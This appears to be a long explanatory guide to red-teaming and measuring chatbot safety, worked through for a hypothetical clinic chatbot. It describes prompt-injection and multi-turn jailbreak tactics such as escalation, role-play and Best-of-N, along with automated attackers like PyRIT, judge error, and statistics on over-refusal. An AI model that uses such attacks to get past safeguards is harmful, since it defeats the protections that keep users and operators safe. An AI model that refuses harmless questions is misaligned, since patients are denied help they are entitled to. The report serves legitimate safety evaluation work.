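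Published results with the classifiers off and on mostly cover prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives figures from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. With extended reasoning on, 31.5% of attempts to hijack the model in a web browser succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

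Safeguards helped much less in an earlier test that allowed repeated attempts. Single attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its graphical interface, succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. VentureBeat reports that by the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The model and the setting differ from those in the browser test, so the number of attempts can't explain the whole difference. But a clinic would still need to know how many tries the attacker had to interpret a figure like "0.5% with safeguards".

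More recently, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 in the browser failed in all 129 test scenarios. That is reassuring for anyone who plans to build a browsing agent on the model, but the final result alone doesn't show whether the model or Anthropic's safeguards stopped the attacks. The difference would matter if the agent ran without those safeguards.

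Readers can easily mistake which configuration a published figure describes. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 stated that its evaluations included safeguards unless it specified otherwise. Two months later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported tests of the model as a coding and computer-use agent without the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. Anyone comparing the two models needs to check the configuration of each test.

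### One application on three models

In *Red-teaming a RAG app with the Azure AI Evaluation SDK*, Fox (2025) tested an application much like the clinic's. Fox, who works at Microsoft, had built a sample chatbot for a fictional outdoor shop. It searches a product database for entries that match the customer's question and adds them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Fox used Microsoft's automated red-teaming agent, in which one language model writes unsafe questions and a toolkit called PyRIT disguises them, for example by encoding the text. The agent sends the plain and disguised versions to the application and uses a model to judge whether each attack succeeded.

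| Model in the application | Where it ran | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Azure, with Microsoft's filters | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Ollama, without those filters | 2% |
| Hermes 3, 3 billion parameters | Ollama, without those filters | 12.5% |

Ollama is a program for running open-weight models. Since only the Azure model had filters, the results can't separate the effect of the filters from that of the model. Fox saw the filter catch many attacks on GPT-4o mini but expected that the model's safety training would have kept its score at 0% without the filter. Running GPT-4o mini without filters or Hermes with them would have tested that. Fox proposed adding a filter to Hermes and repeating the scan before using the model in production.

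The tests also used so few attacks that the difference between 0% and 2% could easily be chance. Seven of 56 attacks on Hermes succeeded, five of them among the 16 about self-harm. The judge counted one success that Fox admits is debatable. In response to a disguised question about how to make a gun, the application recommended a GPS device but added that it was unsuitable for the purpose. Counting this as a failed attack would lower the success rate from 12.5% to 10.7%.

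The most important limit for the clinic is that the attacks covered only the four harm categories of Azure's main filters. The scan did not test for dangerous medical advice, so an application could score 0% and still tell patients to double their dose.

Fox did notice that Hermes tied its harmful answers to the shop's products, which a test of the model alone could not have shown. When asked about explosives, it described a duffel bag for carrying the components as if the shop sold one. A real retailer would have good reason to worry about that answer even if its information was useless to an attacker.

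### What a customer cannot test

Testing the raw model requires permission that most Azure customers don't have. Without it, the clinic can still count the base model's 36 failures, the 140 blocked prompts and the 9 blocked answers, but it can't see what the model would have written in response to the blocked prompts or what it did write in the blocked answers. The clinic would therefore know only that the raw model's failure rate was between 9% (36 failures, if none of those 149 responses were harmful) and 46% (185 failures, if all of them were).

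The clinic can narrow that range by setting the thresholds for the four harm categories to High on a test deployment, so that more probes reach the model. It can also buy the same model from a seller that doesn't filter it by default, although it would have to confirm that the versions match. Microsoft also has an "annotate" action, available for models but not agents, that rates text without blocking it. A single run with that action would show both what the filter would have blocked and how the model answered, so random variation between runs wouldn't affect the comparison. The clinic may need Microsoft's approval to use the action for the harm categories.

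Providers sometimes arrange special access for outside testers. In 2023, Anthropic gave biosecurity experts a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools of its public products, according to the Frontier Model Forum. A clinic is unlikely to get such access, but it should still contact its provider before testing. Microsoft, for example, can suspend or end a customer's access for recurring or severe abuse, and it might mistake 400 harmful probes from one account for such abuse.

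Even the raw model contains its developer's safety post-training. A developer can measure what that training contributes by testing a version without it. Anthropic uses "helpful-only" versions of its models for some evaluations, and describes the one for Claude Opus 5.5 as having reduced safety training. The clinic has no such version. If its raw model fails 60 probes, the clinic can't tell how many more the model would have failed without the safety training, or how many more it might fail if later training weakened the effect of that safety training.

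## How probes are made: testers, instructions and automation

Every rate in the clinic's results depends on which 400 probes its testers wrote. If none of the probes mentions two medicines taken together, the tests will miss every dangerous combination the chatbot would approve.

Microsoft recommends that testers first explore the system without a list of harms and write down anything that seems problematic. Asking them for examples of particular harms at this stage would steer them towards problems the organisation already expects. The organisation then turns the findings into a list, with a definition and examples of each harm. In later rounds, testers work through the list, check whether the mitigations for known harms work, and add any new harms they find. Microsoft recommends doing a first round of this manual testing before any systematic measurement, because the list helps the organisation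 decide what to measure.

Suppose six testers each spend an afternoon asking the clinic's chatbot whatever they like (all the clinic's figures are invented). They collect 70 worrying answers, which the clinic sorts into seven harms, including wrong doses, dangerous combinations of medicines, and reassurance about symptoms that need an ambulance. In the guided round, a tester working on wrong doses asks how much paracetamol to give a baby. The clinic's leaflets cover only adults, and the chatbot suggests half the adult dose. The clinic adds advice about children as an eighth harm, and 50 probes for each harm make up its 400.

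Microsoft suggests prioritizing harms by how severe they are and where they are likely to come up, although writing equal numbers of probes for each harm is convenient. A real clinic would probably write more probes about missed emergencies than about rude replies.

### Choosing the testers

Microsoft advises companies to recruit experts in the product's field, people with security experience, and ordinary users who had no part in building the product. At the clinic, each group would find different failures.

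A pharmacist knows which questions have dangerous answers. She might ask whether a patient on blood-pressure tablets can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Unlike most other testers, she would notice if a fluent, friendly answer left out the risk to the kidneys.

A security tester would try to make the chatbot reveal its system message or another patient's details. Microsoft has such testers look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

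Ordinary users asking about a drug misspell its name or call it "the little white one", and they forget to mention the other tablets they take. A pharmacist may find it hard to write such a probe, because she knows what information the answer depends on and tends to include it. These incomplete questions matter because the models that Kousar and colleagues tested often failed to recognise that information was missing.

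Microsoft suggests considering whether testers should swap assignments between rounds. Swapping brings a fresh view of each harm and keeps testers inventive, but they need time to learn the new instructions. Microsoft also notes that testing ordinary use may take less time than testing attacks.

Someone who probes for self-harm or abuse has to read the model's output. Microsoft's guide suggests a content warning on reports containing such material, but that doesn't help the testers who collected it. The clinic could ask for volunteers to probe for these two harms, tell them beforehand what they are likely to read, keep the sessions short, and let anyone switch to another harm without giving a reason. Swapping assignments also spreads the exposure among testers, though it means more people see the material.

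### How instructions change the results

Testers also need instructions. Microsoft advises including the purpose of the round, how to get access, what kinds of problem to look for, how much time to spend, how to record results, and whom to ask for help. Two organisations could follow this advice and still write very different instructions.

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. They found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. Four concern the text: how narrowly it names a risk, how long it is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm. Another four are the testers' expertise, the system they attack, what they may do to it, and their role in the exercise. The rest are how the organisers judge success, the format for reporting, limits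 on time or queries, whether testers work at the same time, and incentives.

The exercises varied widely in their instructions, length and pay. One told testers to make the AI behave badly, while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each. Human testers worked for 30 minutes to two weeks, and pay ranged from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for experts. Two tests of the same system for the same kind of harm could therefore be conducted very differently.

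To measure how much the text of the instructions matters, the researchers took five sets written for human testers, from exercises by Anthropic, Meta, KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, giving 45 sets in total. The harms were physical harm, psychological harm, and harm to autonomy, which includes copyright infringement in the classification the researchers used. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle version named loss of life, and the most specific version also emphasized making a particular poison.

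The same model then took the tester's place. It wrote 100 attacks for each set of instructions and refined them with PAIR, a published method in which an attacker model revises its prompts over several attempts. The researchers ran the attacks against five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attacks, and got valid results for 20,812. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the responses on a ten-point scale, and a score of six or more counted as a successful attack.

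| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Risk description: broad / middle / specific | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Length: short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Examples: with / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm: with / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Probes succeeded more often with broad or specific descriptions of the risk than with the middle level. Only psychological harm showed a rise from the middle level to the specific one, with rates of 20.7% for broad descriptions, 16.0% for the middle level and 22.7% for specific ones. For the other two harms, success fell steadily as the description became more specific, from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, the rate for physical harm dropped from 13.9% with the broad description to about 5% with either of the others.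 Feffer and colleagues attribute this drop to the model refusing requests about a named lethal harm more readily than vague ones. The best level of detail therefore depends on the harm and on how readily the target refuses requests about it.

Attacks based on instructions with examples succeeded about one and a half times as often as those without. The researchers suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a definition sets a boundary that may provoke refusals. The evidence for this is weaker than for risk descriptions, because the researchers did not vary examples and definitions independently. Each of the five originals either had them or didn't, so some other difference between the originals could explain the result. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a stronger, proprietary model as the attacker, the effects of examples and definitions passed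 the main significance test only without adjustment for other differences between the originals. The effect of length remained significant with that attacker, but it was not significant when the researchers analysed a proprietary target model on its own.

Feffer and colleagues also compared these effects with the effect of changing the target. A typical change (one standard deviation) in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of target model shifted them by a factor of 1.31. They conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model it tests. This holds for the five open-weight models, which were about equally easy to attack. When the researchers added the proprietary model as a sixth target, a typical change of model shifted the odds by a factor of about 5.7. If a clinic is choosing between a weak model and a strong one,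 that choice would probably matter far more than the wording of its instructions.

The experiment used only simulated testers. This let the researchers keep everything fixed except the text, which would be very hard with thousands of human attempts, and show that the text alone changed what the attacks contained. However, a pharmacist who reads a definition of harm won't refuse to continue, as a language model might. She also brings knowledge that isn't in the instructions, and she gets tired. The study gives good reasons to compare instructions using human testers, as Feffer and colleagues intend, but its percentages don't apply to people.

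A higher success rate can also mean a narrower search. If every tester copies the same example, most of their probes may succeed and still reveal only one problem. The clinic's open-ended round would benefit from broad instructions without examples. The guided round needs definitions so that testers agree on which answers are failures, even if the definitions lower the success rate. The clinic should also keep the instructions with the results because, as Feffer and colleagues point out, an exercise cannot rule out harms that nobody asked the testers to look for.

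### Automated probing

Writing probes by hand is slow. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had another language model write them. An attacker model generates questions, the target answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. The target was a chatbot that DeepMind had made from its model Gopher by placing a hand-written introduction before each conversation. The attacker, also Gopher, was given the beginning of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and continued it, producing 500,000 different questions. The classifier marked 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) as offensive.

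The attacker wrote approximately 500,000 questions, and about one in 27 drew an offensive response. The Frontier Model Forum's account of this work mistakenly gives the total as the number that drew offensive responses. The rate is weak evidence about current products because Gopher had only been pretrained.

Perez and colleagues then tried to make the attacker more effective by showing it questions that had already worked, training it on them, and finally using reinforcement learning with a reward for every offensive reply. The most aggressive version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what someone would do if they were invisible worked well. The attacker had mostly found one problem and repeated it, so the tenfold rise in its success rate overstated how much better it had become at finding problems. A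 stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model's writing kept the questions more varied but lowered the success rate somewhat.

Microsoft's AI Red Team uses a more elaborate version of the same design. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, describe an open-source toolkit that began as a collection of one-off scripts and that the team had by then used in more than 100 operations. Fox's scan of the outdoor-shop chatbot relied on it. PyRIT has six parts, and the clinic could use them like this:

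| Part | What it does | In the clinic's test |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Supply seed requests and templates | The question about taking two tablets |
| Converters | Rewrite or disguise a request | A Polish version, or one from a frightened patient |
| Targets | Connect to a model or application | The chatbot, and also the attacker model |
| Scorers | Judge the reply | "Does the answer approve more than the prescribed dose?" |
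| Orchestrators | Run the other parts in order and decide what to send next | A follow-up message if the chatbot declines |
| Memory | Stores every exchange, including the request before conversion | A record of which version of the question failed |

The simplest converters swap letters for similar characters or put the text into a code such as Morse. They test whether a filter works on disguised requests, but few patients would write this way. Converters that use a language model to translate a request or change its tone would help the clinic much more.

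A test that uses a single request can end once the scorer has judged the reply. In a conversation, an attacker model reads the reply, writes another message, and continues until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. In tests on agents, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) found that this loop works best when the target explains why an attack failed and a separate session writes the next one (*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*).

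Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated the loop on Gandalf, a game from Lakera in which a chatbot guards a password, with stronger defences at each of ten levels. GPT-4o, acting as the attacker, obtained the passwords for levels 1 to 4. Scoring was easy because a reply either contains the password or doesn't. The safety of an answer about tablets is harder to judge because it takes medical knowledge, and each scoring mistake distorts the failure rate.

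Some of the clinic's checks can be as simple as the one for a password. Perez and colleagues found that their chatbot gave out real telephone numbers, including hospital numbers, as if they were its own. The clinic can catch this with a short program that compares every telephone number in a reply with the clinic's directory.

Testers who automate their attacks still have to decide which harms to test for. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for automated attackers tend to target harm in general, while instructions for people are more often specific to a field. A clinic that ran a ready-made set of attacks would learn how its chatbot responds to requests about weapons and hate speech, but it would have to write its own seeds and scoring rules to test the chatbot's answers about doses.

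People still have to read some of the output. Feffer and colleagues found stories of murder, abuse and self-harm while checking the results of their automated attacks, and they warn that reviewers of automated tests face exposure similar to that of human testers. A program can also produce such material much faster than a person. The clinic can limit how much people read by having them check only a sample of the scorer's decisions.

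### Single requests and conversations

Many attacks spread a harmful request over several messages. An attacker might begin with a harmless question and escalate gradually, or split the request into parts that each look innocent. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) explains that these methods succeed because no single message would be flagged on its own. Azure's harm classifiers are vulnerable to these attacks for the same reason they would miss the question about sleeping tablets.

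Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared single requests with conversations on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The researchers, who work at Cisco, sent 2,006 single prompts to each model. They also made 6,986 attacks over the course of 1,456 conversations, with tactics that included role-play, gradual escalation and rewording a request after a refusal. Success rates for single prompts ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and for attacks in conversations from 7.89% to 88.30%. Four of the models show how differently the two tests can turn out:

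| Model | Single prompts | Attacks in conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Nova 2 Lite is the weakest of the four on single prompts but the strongest in conversations. All three Amazon models in the study did better in conversations than on single prompts, so additional messages don't always help the attacker. For eight of the 15 models, the attack success rates for single prompts and conversations differed by more than 15 percentage points. A setting can matter as much as the choice of model. Cisco reports that turning on reasoning for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the attack success rate in conversations from 88.30% to 43.47%.

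The single prompts and the conversations were separate collections of attacks, so part of each gap between their figures may come from the content rather than from having a conversation. The rate for conversations is also calculated per attack, with nearly five attacks per conversation, so it isn't the share of conversations that ended in failure. Conley and Chang tested the models without system messages or content filters, so their results are closest to the clinic's raw-model test. Cisco sells products that protect AI applications. Providers have released newer models since the report came out in May 2026. The most relevant detail for the clinic may be that "specialized advice" was among the three types of content on which the models did worst with single prompts.

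An average over many tactics can also mislead. *APort Vault* (2026) tested attempts to make a payment agent transfer money without permission. Across three levels of the test, attacks with forged receipts succeeded once in 2,184 attempts as single messages and 112 times in 2,183 attempts as conversations. Other tactics gained little or nothing from the extra messages. False claims of authority, for example, succeeded 5 times in 18,885 attempts as single messages and 13 times in 17,666 as conversations. Nearly all of the difference came from forged receipts, so an overall ratio would exaggerate the danger of conversations for other tactics. The paper covers only one kind of application, but its advice to report results by technique would suit the clinic too.

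Conversations can also go wrong when nobody is attacking. Suppose a patient mentions in her first message that she has kidney disease, asks about parking and opening hours, and then asks what she can take for a headache. If the chatbot suggests ibuprofen, it has failed to take her kidney disease into account. The clinic can test for this with pairs of probes that contain the same facts and question, one in a single message and the other spread over a conversation. If the chatbot answers the first safely and fails on the second, the clinic knows that the conversation made the difference. Since the chatbot's answers vary, the testers should run each pair several times.

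### What people find and what programs find

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) cites an often-repeated finding by Li and colleagues that people who attacked models through conversations succeeded more than 70% of the time on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, while automated single prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. Because only the people used conversations, the result can't show whether the difference came from using people or from using conversations. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* also mentions an automated system, AutoAdv, that reached a 95% success rate with conversations.

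Perez and colleagues made a more direct, though old, comparison between their generated questions and 2,598 questions that paid testers had written to provoke a chatbot. The testers' questions were themselves offensive 36% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the simplest automated method and at most 19% for the versions with reinforcement learning. The testers more often provoked the chatbot with open abuse, while the automated methods found more cases of inoffensive questions getting offensive replies. Perez and colleagues concluded that the two approaches focus on different failures and complement each other.

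Programs are also better at finding rare failures because they can send so many questions. At a failure rate of 3.7%, a person who tried 20 of the generated questions would have a 47% chance of seeing no offensive reply. If the clinic's chatbot approved a double dose once in a thousand conversations, six testers would probably not see it in an afternoon, but a program could run several thousand variations overnight.

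*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests run entirely by computer miss how people interpret an AI system's output and act on it. The paper presents no experiment. At the clinic, for example, a scorer might pass the chatbot's answer "most people are fine with an extra tablet, but check with your doctor", but a patient at eleven at night might read only the first half. The paper proposes combining red teaming, which identifies failures, with field testing, which shows to what extent they occur in regular use. The clinic could start by having twenty patients ask the chatbot a question of their own and then tell a nurse what they would do next.

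## From single failures to failure rates

A single failure, like the answer about the tablets, shows that a harm is possible but not how common it is. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Testers go looking for failures and follow up whatever works, so they may collect many alarming examples even from a chatbot that rarely fails. Microsoft asks teams to make this clear in their reports so that readers don't treat the examples as a measure of how widespread a harm is.

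To measure how often the chatbot fails, testers use the failures as seeds for a larger set of probes, as Microsoft did with its examples from Bing Chat. The question about the tablets could seed a dozen probes, each with a different drug, dose, patient or wording. Testers write down what a safe answer to each probe must contain. They settle the whole set before running it, because dropping probes that the chatbot handled well would raise the failure rate even though the chatbot hadn't changed.

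Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft want testers to define what they are measuring before they count anything. That means stating which outputs qualify as failures, what range of requests the probes represent, and the test conditions, such as how many attempts an attacker gets.

### Attack success rate and defect rate

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial probes on which the model fails. The clinic's base model failed on 36 of the 400 invented probes, so its attack success rate is 9%.

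Many studies that report an attack success rate count the attacker's goals, not the individual attacks. If an attacker words the same request in 50 ways and one of them works, these studies record one success out of one, while a study that counts every attack, as Conley and Chang's did for conversations, would record one out of 50.

The attack success rate also gives a slightly careless answer the same weight as a lethal one. A defect rate takes severity into account. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), Microsoft's report on a family of small language models, rates outputs from 0 (no harm) to 7 (severe harm) and defines the defect rate at severity *x* as:

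DR-*x* = outputs with severity *x* or higher / all outputs

Suppose a pharmacist rates ten answers 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 5 and 7. DR-1 is 50%, DR-3 is 30% and DR-5 is 20%. Changing the threshold can change the defect rate as much as changing the model. In Microsoft's report, Phi-3-medium has a defect rate of 11.1% for jailbreaks and 1.0% for requests to continue harmful text, but the first figure is a DR-1 and the second is a DR-3. A reader can't tell how much of the gap would remain at the same threshold.

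### What 400 probes can show

If the clinic wrote another 400 probes of the same kind, it probably wouldn't get exactly 36 failures again. A confidence interval gives a range for the underlying rate. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, is:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of probes, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.09 and *n* = 400, the interval runs from about 6.6% to 12.2%. If the clinic repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true rate.

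The formula assumes that the probes are independent, but probes grown from the same seed often aren't. In the worst case, the 400 probes are 100 questions in four wordings each, and all four wordings of a question pass or fail together. The clinic then has 9 failures in 100 questions, and the interval widens to between 4.8% and 16.2%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had a similar problem because it drew many comparisons from the same 82 scientific papers. It resampled whole papers 10,000 times to see how much the result varied, and the clinic could do the same with whole seeds.

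Using the same probes in both tests makes the comparison more precise, because only the probes with different results matter. The clinic's application failed 14 probes that the base model had passed, and passed 6 that the base model had failed. A fair coin tossed 20 times would give a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. The 14 new failures still need fixing, but the split is weak evidence that the application is more dangerous overall.

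A test with no failures also leaves the true failure rate uncertain. If that rate is *p*, the chance that all 400 probes pass is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.75%, so the clinic could not rule out any rate below that. Statisticians estimate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of probes, a shortcut called the rule of three. To rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand, the clinic would need about 3,000 probes without a failure, and even that may not be enough for an error that could kill someone.

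### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again, and so can a patient who didn't like the answer. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63%. The same chatbot could therefore have a published attack success rate of 1% or 63%, depending on whether the tester stopped after one attempt or 100.

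Real attempts usually aren't independent, because some requests are much easier to get through than others. For example, two chatbots might each fail 1% of the time on a single try. The first has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the probe. The second always fails on one probe in a hundred and never on the rest. After 100 attempts at each probe, the first has failed at least once on about 63% of the probes, while the second has still failed on only 1%. The attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat reported fell between these extremes. At the first-attempt success rate of 17.8%, independent attempts would almost certainly have succeeded at least once by the 200th, but the actual success rate by then was 78.6%.

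The clinic should run each probe several times, record every result, and report both the failure rate for a single attempt and the share of probes that failed at least once. A tester can't work out one figure from the other without knowing how the failures are spread across the probes.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues show how much a difference in the number of attempts can distort a comparison. They re-examined a paper by Huang and colleagues that compared two attacks on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Greedy Coordinate Gradient searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request, while Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 31% for the first and 89% for the second.

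The comparison used one response per request for the character-string method. For the other method, it used 392 responses per request (eight under each of 49 settings), and a model picked the most promising one. Even a request with only a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own experiment on Llama 2, with 100 harmful requests and 49 responses to each under every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random. More randomness mostly gave more requests a small chance of success, and repeated attempts made at least one success more likely.

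In another test, they sent 160 plain requests, with no attack technique, 50 times each. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues, who wrote those requests, reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, and less than 60% for many of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a new attack should at least outperform sending the plain request repeatedly.

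The probes and the definition of harm also have to match. Chu and colleagues' 160 "harmful" requests include one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities in that set and found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answers acceptable requests like these gets a high attack success rate even though it is behaving properly. The clinic would have the same problem if it compared its 9% with a rate from a team that accepts dosage advice with a disclaimer.

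### Probes and patients

The 9% rate comes from questions that the testers wrote to make the model fail, and patients mostly ask about other things. In *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, Microsoft adds a similar warning to its chart of harmful responses, because its red team wrote the prompts to elicit harm.

To estimate the failure rate in real use, the clinic needs to know how often patients send messages like its probes. Suppose that one message in 200 resembles a probe and that the model fails on 9% of those. Then 0.005 × 0.09 = 0.00045, so about one message in 2,200 would lead to a failure of this kind. The true rate could be lower, because patients' questions may be less extreme than the testers', or higher, because patients make mistakes that no tester imagined. To find out, clinicians would have to review a random sample of real conversations, with the patients' consent.

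The failure rate on probes is still useful for comparing versions of the chatbot, as long as the probes stay the same. It also shows what a determined user could get from the chatbot, regardless of how the average patient uses it.

### When the judge is wrong

The count of 36 assumes that someone judged every answer correctly. In large tests, the judge is usually a classifier or another language model, and two figures describe its accuracy. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real failures it flags. Specificity is the share of harmless answers it passes.

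Suppose the clinic's judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. It flags about 32 of the 36 real failures and wrongly flags 3% of the other 364 answers, or about 11, for a total of 43. The clinic would report a failure rate of 10.75% when the true rate is 9%. Even a fairly accurate judge can overcount failures when most answers are harmless, because there are many more chances for a false alarm than for a missed failure.

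If *r* is the true failure rate and *f* is the share of answers that the judge flags, then:

*f* = sensitivity × *r* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *r*)

Solving for *r* gives the correction:

*r* = (*f* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the clinic, that is (0.1075 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0775 / 0.87 = 0.089, or about 36 failures in 400. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the classic way to use an imperfect test to estimate how common something is.

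The hard part is measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which requires people to label a sample of answers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, GPT-5.4 judged whether two comments from reviews of scientific papers made the same point. It recognised 61 of 70 matching pairs and 91 of 94 non-matching ones, so its specificity was about 0.97, the same as that of the clinic's invented judge. But three mistakes in 94 are consistent with a false-alarm rate from about 1% to 9%. The clinic's 43 flags would mean about 44 real failures at a 1% rate, but only about 9 at a 9% rate. The clinic needs a much larger sample of harmless answers before it can rely on the correction.

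*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, as it is with a weak judge. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, a rise of one percentage point in the judge's flag rate would raise the estimated failure rate by five points. The same paper considers an alternative, PPI++, which starts from the failure rate that people found in the labelled sample and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's flag rates on the full test and on the sample.

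Recent measurements suggest that many judges are weak. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority votes of human labellers on 596 responses from HarmBench. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the real failures, but only 83.5% of its flags were correct, so it would report about 117 failures for every 100 real ones. The other three judges, general chat models with grading instructions, caught only 6% to 65% of the failures, though 81% to 94% of their flags were correct. The weakest would report at most about seven failures for every 100 real ones. The same model could therefore look dangerous or almost perfectly safe depending on the judge.

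In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers in Munich and Montreal attacked four open-weight models with five methods and compared four published judges with 6,642 human labels. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The researchers suggest that judges struggle because attacks distort the model's output, writing style varies between models, and some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than others.

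The result applies to difficult cases more than to typical ones. The researchers had people label only the responses that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. This left out the many plain refusals that any judge would pass. By the paper's counts, people agreed with StrongREJECT on 1,437 of the 6,642 responses, or about 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). Nobody checked the responses that StrongREJECT had passed, so the study can't show how many failures StrongREJECT missed.

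Repeated attempts make a judge's false alarms more damaging. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the response that the judge rates most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, the attack will almost certainly be counted as a success within 10,000 attempts, even against a model that never gives a harmful answer.

Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* both recommend multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. For the clinic, this correction would give about 32 failures. It removes the 11 false alarms but doesn't add the 4 failures that the judge missed, so it works well only for a judge that misses very few failures. For Gao's weakest judge, it would lower a figure that was already far too low.

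A judge can also distort a comparison between two models even if it is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each fail half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly. On the first model, it catches 90% of the failures but flags 30% of the harmless answers, which gives a measured failure rate of 60%. On the second, it catches 76% of the failures and flags 16% of the harmless answers, which gives 46%. The second model therefore appears much safer, although the two are equally safe. Testers need to check the judge separately on each model, and again after any change that alters how the answers read.

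The clinic has another reason to check its judge against a pharmacist. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the labellers assessed whether the model was willing to comply with a harmful request and ignored whether its information was correct. The patient who asked about the tablets requested nothing improper, and the answer is dangerous because its information is wrong. A judge that learned to spot compliance might pass that answer. With only 400 answers, the pharmacist could read them all. The judge becomes useful when the clinic runs thousands of probes, and by then the clinic has 400 expert labels to test it against.

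### Refusals of harmless requests

A chatbot that refused every question would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless to patients, so testers also need to measure over-refusal.

A common test for this is XSTest. It has 250 safe prompts, many of which merely sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. In a clinic, a similar harmless question might be how to kill head lice. In *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, Microsoft gives these results for models from 2024:

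| Model | Harmful prompts refused (of 200) | Harmless prompts refused (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |

Models that refused more harmful prompts usually refused more harmless ones too, which Microsoft describes as a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. But the trade-off isn't fixed. Llama-3 and Phi-3-medium refused almost the same number of harmful prompts (163 and 158), but Llama-3 refused only 6 harmless prompts while Phi-3-medium refused 31. Testing only the harmful prompts would have missed this difference. Microsoft says that Llama-3 "slightly outperforms" Phi-3-medium, which might understate the difference for users whose ordinary questions were refused.

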